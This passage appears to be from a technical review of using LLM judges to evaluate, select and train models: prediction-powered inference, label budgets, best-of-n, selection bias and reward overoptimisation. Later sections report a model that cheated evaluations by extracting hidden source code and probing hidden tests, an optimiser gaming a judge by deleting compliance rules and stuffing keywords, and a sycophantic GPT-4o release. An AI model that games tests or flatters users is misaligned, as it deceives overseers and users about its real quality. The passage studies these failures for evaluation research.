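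The limit is tighter for less accurate models. A step in the proof of a more general version shows that a judge no more accurate than the model can multiply the effective number of gold labels by at most 2b, where b is the model's true score. For a model scoring 70%, such a judge can make 400 labels worth at most 560. The judges in the table that made them worth 625 and 800 must therefore be more accurate than the model. If they are unbiased, they agree with the gold labels about 83% and 88% of the time.

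The ceiling is much lower when the judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing the model's answers with its own, and the model gets right everything the judge does. Each gold label is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge. With an 80% accurate judge and a 90% accurate model, it is worth about 1.01.

Dorner and colleagues prove that tuned PPI has the lowest variance of any unbiased method when scores are yes or no, the developer picks answers to label at random, and the method uses no other information about the prompts. Under those conditions, a better correction can't raise the limit. The weakest assumption behind the limit is that the judge is no more accurate than the model, which makes sense only when marking an answer is about as hard as producing it. In general, the maximum saving is two divided by the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's, so it rises from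 two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes. Savings above two are therefore possible even for a leading model if marking is much easier than the task, or if there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

Win rates are another important exception. When two chatbots are closely matched, each wins about half the comparisons, so almost any useful judge has an agreement rate above the "true score" of 50% and the theorem doesn't apply. For an unbiased judge with agreement rate r, the correlation is then 2r − 1. How closely the judge matches human taste therefore limits how much each gold label is worth. Agreement of 85% makes each one worth 1.96 labels, and 95% makes it worth 5.3.

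### Savings in experiments

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in gold labels for real judges and models. On MMLU, the value of a label stayed below two, often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. They also note that earlier applications of PPI to model evaluation rarely made labels worth more than 1.5.

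A judge that reports a probability instead of a yes or no does somewhat better. Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama-3.1-405B gave to each model's chosen answer on MMLU. This raised the value of labels for every model they tested. The value rose to slightly above two for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

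Newer judges can save much less than this when people's preferences are hard to predict. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two answers people had preferred on Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 human verdicts for each pair. The judges' error rates imply correlations between about 0.14 and 0.47, so a label was worth between 1.02 and 1.3. (The study estimated those error rates from only 10% of the verdicts, so they are rough.)

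With that 10% as gold labels, tuned PPI gave 90% confidence intervals 27 to 30 points wide. By the textbook formula, the same 41 to 49 labels with no judge would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, which suggests that these judges saved few or no gold labels. Intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts were much worse. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, they never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

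### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, works backwards from the judge's error rates. Under this method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, the developer uses the gold labels to estimate how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, then solves for the true score:

- true score = (reported score − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

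For the example judge, with rates of 28% and 12%, a reported 70% gives (0.70 − 0.28)/0.60 = 70%. The division magnifies every error in the estimated rates. If the judge is correct only 60% of the time on both right and wrong answers, the denominator is 0.2 and any error in the numerator grows fivefold.

Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for every imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that tuned PPI has a lower one still. Applying their formulas to the example judge, with 400 gold labels and unlimited judge calls, gives these results:

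| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 2.29 points | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.06 points | 225 |
| Ordinary PPI | 2.05 points | 500 |
| Tuned PPI | 1.83 points | 625 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge's scores. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, nearly the whole scale.

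Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI if the judge's error rates are constant. A developer can then estimate those rates on one set of answers and apply them to another with a different share of right answers, whereas PPI needs a random sample from the answers being measured. But a judge's error rates often change from model to model, so the assumption is doubtful when a developer evaluates a new model, which is when the method would be most convenient.

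For scores on a scale, a method from Chen and colleagues can improve on tuned PPI. Before applying the correction, it replaces each judge score with the average gold score of answers that received it, estimated from the labelled sample. If answers rated 1, 2 and 3 have average gold scores of 1, 2 and 9, three separate averages can capture that pattern better than any single weight λ. In simulations, the method gave narrower intervals than tuned PPI when the relationship between judge and gold scores was curved, and equally wide ones when it was a straight line. With yes-or-no scores, the two methods are equivalent.

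### Deciding which answers to send to an expert

PPI takes the number of gold labels as given, but a developer usually has a budget to split between experts and judge calls. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best split. The judge scores every answer, and each answer then has some probability of also going to an expert. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides each correction by that probability, so the correction for an answer with a 5% chance of going to an expert counts 20 times.

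In the simplest rule, the probability is the same for every answer:

- probability = √(cost ratio × judge error / (Var(gold) − judge error))

The cost ratio is the price of a judge call divided by the price of a gold label, and the judge error is the average squared difference between judge and gold scores. If the judge error is nearly as large as Var(gold), or larger, the best probability is 1, so the developer should send everything to the expert.

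Suppose a gold label costs $5, a judge call costs 1 cent, and the budget is $2,000. The developer first rescales the example judge's scores to match the gold labels as closely as possible, which lowers the judge's squared error to (1 − ρ²) × Var(gold), or 0.134. Under the formula, the expert then labels about 6% of answers. The budget covers roughly 6,490 judge calls, costing $65, and 387 gold labels. The standard error is 1.9 points. Without a judge, the same precision would take about 585 labels, or $2,925.

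Under the active rule, the probability that an answer gets a gold label is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that answer. When that error is above a threshold, the expert always labels the answer. If the judge is nearly always right on simple arithmetic but often wrong on proofs, most of the gold labels go to proofs.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use simulations to identify three conditions under which this rule beats labelling everything. The judge's average error must be small compared with the variance of the gold labels, the judge must be much cheaper than the expert, and its expected error must differ widely between answers. Without the third condition, the active rule does no better than the fixed probability. For yes-or-no labels, the first and third conditions conflict, because a judge that is accurate overall makes few errors, which leaves little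 room for its expected error to differ between answers.

The largest savings came from estimating the win rate of GPT-4 over Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. The active rule reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed with gold labels alone. This saving exceeds the factor of two, but that limit doesn't apply here because the theorem's conditions didn't hold. The "gold" rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts rather than a person, and the cheap rater was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on other comparisons. A model trained to copy another model is likely to match it better than either matches people.

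On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the active rule improved only slightly on the fixed probability. The gains were often much larger when the rule was given the judge's actual error on each answer, so the main difficulty was predicting where the judge would be wrong. A developer with no labels also has to label some answers to set the active rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200, which reduced the benefit at small budgets. The fixed probability needs only an estimate of the judge's average error, and it beat gold labels alone in all their experiments.

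### Very small samples

Many evaluations have fewer than 100 gold labels, which is too few for some of the large-sample formulas. With 30 labels, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. So the labels could be worth between 1.1 and 2.6 times their number, and the estimate of λ is just as uncertain.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates this situation and offers rules of thumb. A judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, at which point each gold label is worth about 1.5 labels used without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge is not worth using. The example judge, at 0.36, falls just short of the recommended level. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 gold labels, and it shrinks the estimated λ to limit the influence of chance patterns in a small sample. The paper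 cites earlier work in which PPI sometimes did worse than gold labels alone when labels were very scarce, so the guarantee that tuned PPI never does worse holds only for large samples.

The simulations also tested what happens when researchers show that the judge agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its uncorrected scores. For most agreement measures on rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise. Versions of nine common tests corrected with PPI kept false positives near the intended rate, provided that the labelled answers were chosen at random and not for convenience.

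Small samples can still be useful if the judge is good enough. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies PPI to product search, where the metric is the share of the top four results that are relevant. People label individual results, but the metric is calculated for a whole query. Divekar therefore has the judge give a probability of relevance for each of the four results, then calculates the expected metric over the 16 possible combinations of relevant and irrelevant results.

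With 30 gold-labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 more cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 gold labels would give alone. Claude 3 Haiku's judgments cut it to 3.86, equivalent to about 40 gold labels. Sonnet's judgments cost $946 and Haiku's $79. The benefit levelled off at about 100 judged queries per gold label, so 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same precision as 60,000. If cost is proportional to the number of queries, 3,000 judgments would cost about $47 with Sonnet and $4 with Haiku.

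In a live search system, the method ranked three versions using 100 human labels and 8,400 judgments, and a test on customers confirmed the order. The judge's scores alone did not separate the versions. The result is encouraging, but a random guess would order three versions correctly one time in six.

### Using a panel of judges

A developer who keeps only the most accurate of several judges may lose useful information from the others' mistakes. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the developer knows to reverse its verdicts. When a weak judge disagrees with the others, the answer may be hard to assess.

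Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested this on four benchmarks with known correct answers and 38 to 174 judges each. Li estimated the probability that the first answer in each pair was better by weighting each judge by its accuracy on gold-labelled pairs, combining the verdicts, and adjusting the resulting probabilities to match how often they proved correct. Keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. With five judges, log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was 19% higher on JudgeBench, 31% higher on RewardBench, 22% higher on LLMBar (a set of instruction-following tests) and 123% higher on RewardBench 2.

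The losses were tiny in absolute terms (on JudgeBench, 0.016 with all the judges and 0.019 with five), so the percentages make the difference look larger than it is. Before the final adjustment, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. On LLMBar, keeping the best ten did at least as well as keeping all 53. Li also proves that extra judges can't hurt, but the proof assumes that the developer knows how reliable each judge is, which a small labelled sample can't establish for a hundred judges.

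A panel's probability can replace a single judge's score in PPI. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the variance left for the gold labels to resolve is the average squared gap between those probabilities and the gold labels. A panel that narrows this gap makes each gold label more useful, even if its majority verdicts are no more accurate. But training the panel also uses gold labels. Li used half of each benchmark, or 175 labelled pairs for JudgeBench and about 1,490 for RewardBench. A developer with only 100 labels in total will probably do better with one good judge and a single weight λ.

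## What changes when a judge's score decides which model is chosen?

When a developer scores several candidates and keeps the winner, the judge's errors no longer average out. A model wins partly because it is good and partly because the judge happened to overrate it, so the winner's score is usually too high. This selection bias affects any score used to pick a winner, including human votes and automated tests.

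### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose a developer has ten candidate models whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge's bias also differs between models, perhaps because one model's formatting raises its scores, and these biases have a standard deviation of 1 point. If quality and bias are independent and normally distributed, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.4 points above the average candidate. Quality accounts for four fifths of the variance in the scores, so the winner's true advantage is about 2.8 points.

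| Standard deviation of judge bias | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |

A more biased judge chooses a worse model but gives it a higher score. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. If the bias has a standard deviation of 2, the winner among 100 candidates appears to be 7.1 points above average but is actually 3.5 points above. Searching 100 candidates still finds a better model than searching ten, but it exaggerates the improvement by 3.5 points instead of 2.2.

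More judge calls reduce the random error but not this bias. If the judge whose bias has a standard deviation of 1 point scores 400 answers per model, sampling adds a standard error of about 2.3 points. The winner then appears 4.9 points above average but is actually 1.9 above. With 40,000 answers per model, it appears 3.5 points above average and is actually 2.7 above, almost the same as with unlimited calls.

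### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Best-of-n makes a similar choice at every prompt, and the judge has to rank answers that may be nearly equal in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models: two from a 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared GPT-5's choices with the dataset's reference scores, which serve as the gold labels but are only a proxy for true quality.

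Across all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation, calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, was only 0.27.

Landesberg also measured recovery, which is the quality gained by following the judge instead of picking at random, divided by the gain from always picking the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random picking.

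The global correlation looks better because some prompts get low scores whatever the answer. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. These shares imply that agreement about prompts contributed about 0.41 to the global correlation, while agreement about answers to the same prompt contributed only 0.06. A judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random could still have a global correlation of about 0.41.

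Recalibrating a judge's scores can correct a reported average, but if the scores stay in the same order, the winner stays the same too. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, their global correlation rose by an average of 23%, but recovery hardly changed.

The five judges varied widely on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
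|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover 50% of the possible gain, and about 0.76 to recover 75%. These thresholds are rough. By the same estimate, 0.17 should be enough to recover 25%, but GPT-5 recovered only 21% with a correlation of 0.27.

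A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the answers used to test it. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's global correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating the other four answers. A developer who tests a judge on a mixture of good and terrible answers will overestimate how well it chooses among good ones.

### Does pairwise judging help?

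GPT-5 had difficulty partly because it used only about 20 different scores. When it scored two answers to the same prompt, they tied in 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. Landesberg therefore showed it both answers at once and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in this best-of-2 task rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Including 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer raised overall recovery, but both methods judged the same pairs.

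The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test with four answers, where judges compared all six pairs. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with pairwise comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. The pairwise method also used more than twice as many tokens. But these tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was nearly four times its figure in the main study, so the results may not generalise. A developer who plans to use best-of-4 should test the judge in that setting.

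For choosing a whole model, where random mistakes on individual prompts cancel, Landesberg accepts that global agreement can be a suitable measure.

### How far best-of-n moves a policy

The usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, comes from ranking all the policy's possible answers by the judge's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If every individual answer has a negligible probability, a random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n samples falls at rank u with probability density n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula.

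*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value. It overstates the divergence when the policy often repeats an answer. With two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.8 for n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the policy's most likely answer. For n = 16, if no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats. It is therefore accurate for long free-text answers at moderate n, but can be badly wrong for multiple-choice answers or short labels. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the formula as a bound, along with bounds for other measures of divergence.

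The formula depends only on n, not on the judge. When repeats and ties are rare, a judge that ranked answers alphabetically would move the policy as far as a perfect judge would. The divergence therefore measures how much selection occurred, not whether it helped.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n can beat a single answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, going by the judge's own scores. That limit is 80% for four samples, 94% for 16 and 99% for 100. Most of the possible gain in win rate therefore comes from the first few samples, but the bound on the divergence keeps rising, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 3.6 at n = 100.

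### Default judges that approve wrong code

Developers often start with a judge prompt that comes with an evaluation framework. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, checked 27 default configurations from eight widely used frameworks for "commit-first" judging, in which the judge solves the task before it sees the candidate's answer and accepts that answer only if it matches its own. Of the 24 configurations for tasks where commit-first judging makes sense, none used it. Nine told the judge to reason step by step with the candidate's answer already in view. In earlier work cited by Gozel, that method accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while commit-first judging accepted 1.2%.

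Gozel then used one of the default configurations from the DeepEval framework to select Python programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two best from each round served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and half from tests visible to the selection loop. A separate set of hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

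One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The typical program merged intervals that didn't touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The judge found the responsible line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. None of the visible tests included an input that would expose the bug.

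With commit-first judging, none of the 96 programs in either run scored that highly while failing the hidden tests. On another task, reading durations written as text, the change raised the number of wrongly approved programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input, so the method rewarded programs that did the same. On the remaining two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start and there was nothing to exploit.

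The gap between score and correctness on the interval task was there from the first round, so the selection loop probably didn't have to search for the judge's weakness. The programs and the judge appear to have shared an error about the task, which the selection loop had no way to correct.

Gozel suggests checking a judge by having it solve the task several times and running its solutions against hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time, and as a judge it wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs. Neither model solved the duration task. The whole check cost about 18 pence.

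The check also casts some doubt on the success of commit-first judging. If Opus solves the interval task only a third of the time, it would commit to a correct solution in both runs about one time in nine. Three attempts are too few to establish the rate, but the method may depend on which solution the judge writes first. The experiment also covered only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

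### When the labels themselves are wrong

Gold labels can lead to the wrong choice too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also describes a production system in which an optimiser rewrote the instructions for a language model that reviewed contracts. The software that loaded human reviewers' decisions looked for specific text in each record. When that text was missing, the software marked the contract as compliant, even if the reviewer had written that it wasn't.

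One such contract lacked mandatory tax clauses. The reviewing model correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the faulty label and counted this as a mistake. To raise the score, the optimiser deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions, which left the model unable to find the problem. In an ordinary evaluation, the label would only have made one correct answer look wrong.

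Holding back some cases wouldn't reliably catch this. If the held-back labels pass through the same software, they can contain the same error and reward the same deletion. Someone has to compare a sample of them with the reviewers' original comments.

In another case from the same system, the judge's labels were not at fault, but the judge favoured explanations containing certain keywords. The optimiser told the reviewing model to put those keywords in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding defects.

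A judge's instructions can also be chosen because they happened to score well. The developers tuned one judge until its ratings exactly matched the reference on 80% of 15 code directories. Across all 54 directories, the match rate was only 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 not used for tuning. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since a model produced most of those for the 39, but the result still shows that a high score on the cases used for tuning is weak evidence of how the judge will do on others.

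### The GPT-4o release

Human approval can be a misleading signal when choosing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model mainly because of the positive signals from users.

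The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

The feedback that decided the choice came from people, not an AI judge, but it was biased in favour of this model. Testing the model on more users would have measured their immediate approval more precisely without showing whether its advice was good for them. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

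OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it lists them among the measures it uses in A/B tests. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and that model is then likely to do well in an A/B test based on similar ratings. OpenAI overruled its expert testers, who were the more independent check.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

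Human votes also decide the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private variants there and were allowed to publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

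The paper proves that the highest of several scores is, on average, higher than a typical one whenever the scores vary. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, and puts the gain from testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises a simulation by Singh and colleagues for mixing random error with real differences between variants. Finding the best variant is a legitimate use of a leaderboard, and only the random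 part of the winner's lead is misleading. The simulation is also a weak basis for a precise estimate, because its results depend on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants would differ, and their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for 20 variants in another.

The two sides' other figures are easier to reconcile. The identical copies had confidence intervals of about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which requires roughly four times as many votes. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many votes each variant has when the company chooses. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' final scores, so their study doesn't show how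 much any real release gained.

LMArena is right that the random part of the bias shrinks as new votes arrive after a release. But new votes don't correct for voters' tastes. If a variant wins because its style appeals to voters, the next 3,000 voters will probably prefer it too.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the definition of success

An automated scorer can also mislead. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR scored the model on software tasks and ran its own checks for cheating.

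GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same tools. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and on another it submitted code designed to expose the hidden tests. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
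| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gets roughly the same result as Claude Opus 4.6 and a lower one than Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, it would look far ahead of both. Running the same tasks more often would not settle which rule is right. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated isn't a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

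METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had supplied those benchmark results and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

A developer who picks the scoring rule after seeing the results is selecting among definitions of success as well as among models. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this, although the rule may still be a poor one.

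### Using the judge to shortlist and gold labels to decide

A judge can be useful even if it doesn't identify the best model. Evaluators can use it to narrow the field cheaply, then use gold labels to choose among the remaining models.

1. The judge scores every candidate on the same prompts, and the developer keeps the top few.
2. The developer collects the finalists' answers to new prompts and buys gold labels for them. The labellers don't see the judge's scores or the models' names.
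3. The developer chooses a winner from the gold labels, combined with the judge's scores if the typical size of the judge's bias is known.
4. To report the winner's quality, the developer uses further labels that played no part in the choice.

The labels must be fresh because selection bias also affects a candidate's score on labels that helped to choose it. The candidate probably did well partly by luck, and the same labels can't show how much.

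For the same ten candidates and the judge whose bias has a standard deviation of 2 points, the table shows approximately how good the chosen model is under different rules if the judge shortlists three. It assumes unlimited judge calls and a true score of around 70% for each model. It also assumes that on 10% of shared prompts, one of any two finalists is right and the other wrong.

| How the developer makes the final choice | True lead over the average candidate |
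|---|---|
| Take the judge's top scorer | 2.2 points |
| 400 gold labels per finalist on separate prompts, ignoring the judge | 2.3 points |
| The same labels, combined with the judge's scores | 2.4 points |
| 400 gold labels per finalist on shared prompts, combined with the judge's scores | 2.7 points |
| Perfect knowledge of the three finalists | 2.9 points |
| Perfect knowledge of all ten candidates | 3.1 points |

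When the finalists are tested on separate prompts and chosen by gold labels alone, 1,200 labels barely improve the choice, because each finalist's gold average has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is larger than the judge's bias. Testing the finalists on the same prompts helps much more, as it does in any comparison between models. Limiting the shortlist to three models loses little, since knowing the other seven perfectly would add only about 0.2 points.

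The developer combines each finalist's gold and judge scores in a weighted average, giving more weight to the score with the smaller error variance. Setting the weights requires an estimate of how much the judge's bias varies between models, which can come from gold labels on earlier models. A developer without that estimate can rely on gold labels alone, but needs enough of them.

LMArena has adopted part of this design. If a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct the winner's published score, but they don't change which variant was chosen, and they come from the same kind of voters as the old ones. Gold labels can correct a bias in the first stage only if they come from a source that doesn't share it. For example, if the first stage measured whether users liked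 a model's advice, experts could check the advice.

Best-of-n needs a different arrangement, because nobody can buy a gold label for every answer a running system produces. The developer has to choose which prompts to send to an expert. Landesberg tested a rule that asks the judge for a confidence interval around each score and picks the prompts with the widest intervals. When a quarter of the prompts could go to the expert, this rule captured 26% of the improvement over random choice that perfect targeting would have achieved. Picking the prompts where the judge's top scores were closest captured 5%, hardly better than picking at random.

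When a judge picks the shortlist, gold labels for the shortlisted models can't show that a rejected model was better. If the judge makes the same mistake as most of the candidates, as Opus did on the interval task, the shortlist may contain only models that make that mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving a place on the shortlist for a candidate chosen by a different judge or at random.

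## What happens to quality when a model is trained against a judge?

When a developer trains a model against a judge, quality usually rises at first, but with enough training it often levels off or falls while the judge's score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern extensively, in their simulation with a gold judge.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gold reward turned out to depend in a regular way on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured that distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a formula to each method:

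- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural. Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with the original policy at zero. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes the judge's errors reduce quality more as the policy moves away from the original. Both coefficients depend on the judge and the optimisation method.

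The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the peak takes three steps to find:

1. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β.
2. The slope is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).
3. Putting this value back into the formula gives a gold reward of βd at the peak.

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8, when log d is 1.5. At that point, d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats.

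| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

A developer doesn't have to stop exactly at the peak, because the curve is fairly flat around it. Stopping at 10 nats instead of 20 loses 5% of the best possible gain, and stopping at 40 loses 7%. But the peak's position is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.36 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 35. A limit on divergence that suits one judge may therefore stop training much too early or too late with another, and a developer needs gold labels to find the right limit.

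Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small changes, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at zero. Gao and colleagues found no good formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly linearly with d.

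In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for small and large judges, while β fell steadily as the judge got bigger. A bigger judge therefore didn't speed up the early gains, but the gold score peaked later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence.

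In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve quality at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. But Liu and colleagues later tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 in a different set-up, and gold scores fell with all of them.

The reinforcement-learning formula also suggests that retraining the judge periodically would increase the final gold reward. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a newly retrained judge, and α and β stay the same, the increase is βd log k. In the example, four rounds would raise the reward from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

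### Training directly on preferences

Quality also rises and then falls under DPO and similar methods, although they have no separate judge to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods by training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates fell when the limit on how far a model could move from its starting point was too loose, and models with loose limits often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

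The formulas for reinforcement learning and best-of-n both fitted these win rates well, and about equally so. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, whereas policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiments. This is perhaps because a model trained with DPO also acts as its own reward model, and a smaller one is a worse judge. A model's accuracy in predicting the labelled preferences was almost unrelated to its win rate, at least among models of the same size.

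### Tracking false credit in a rubric

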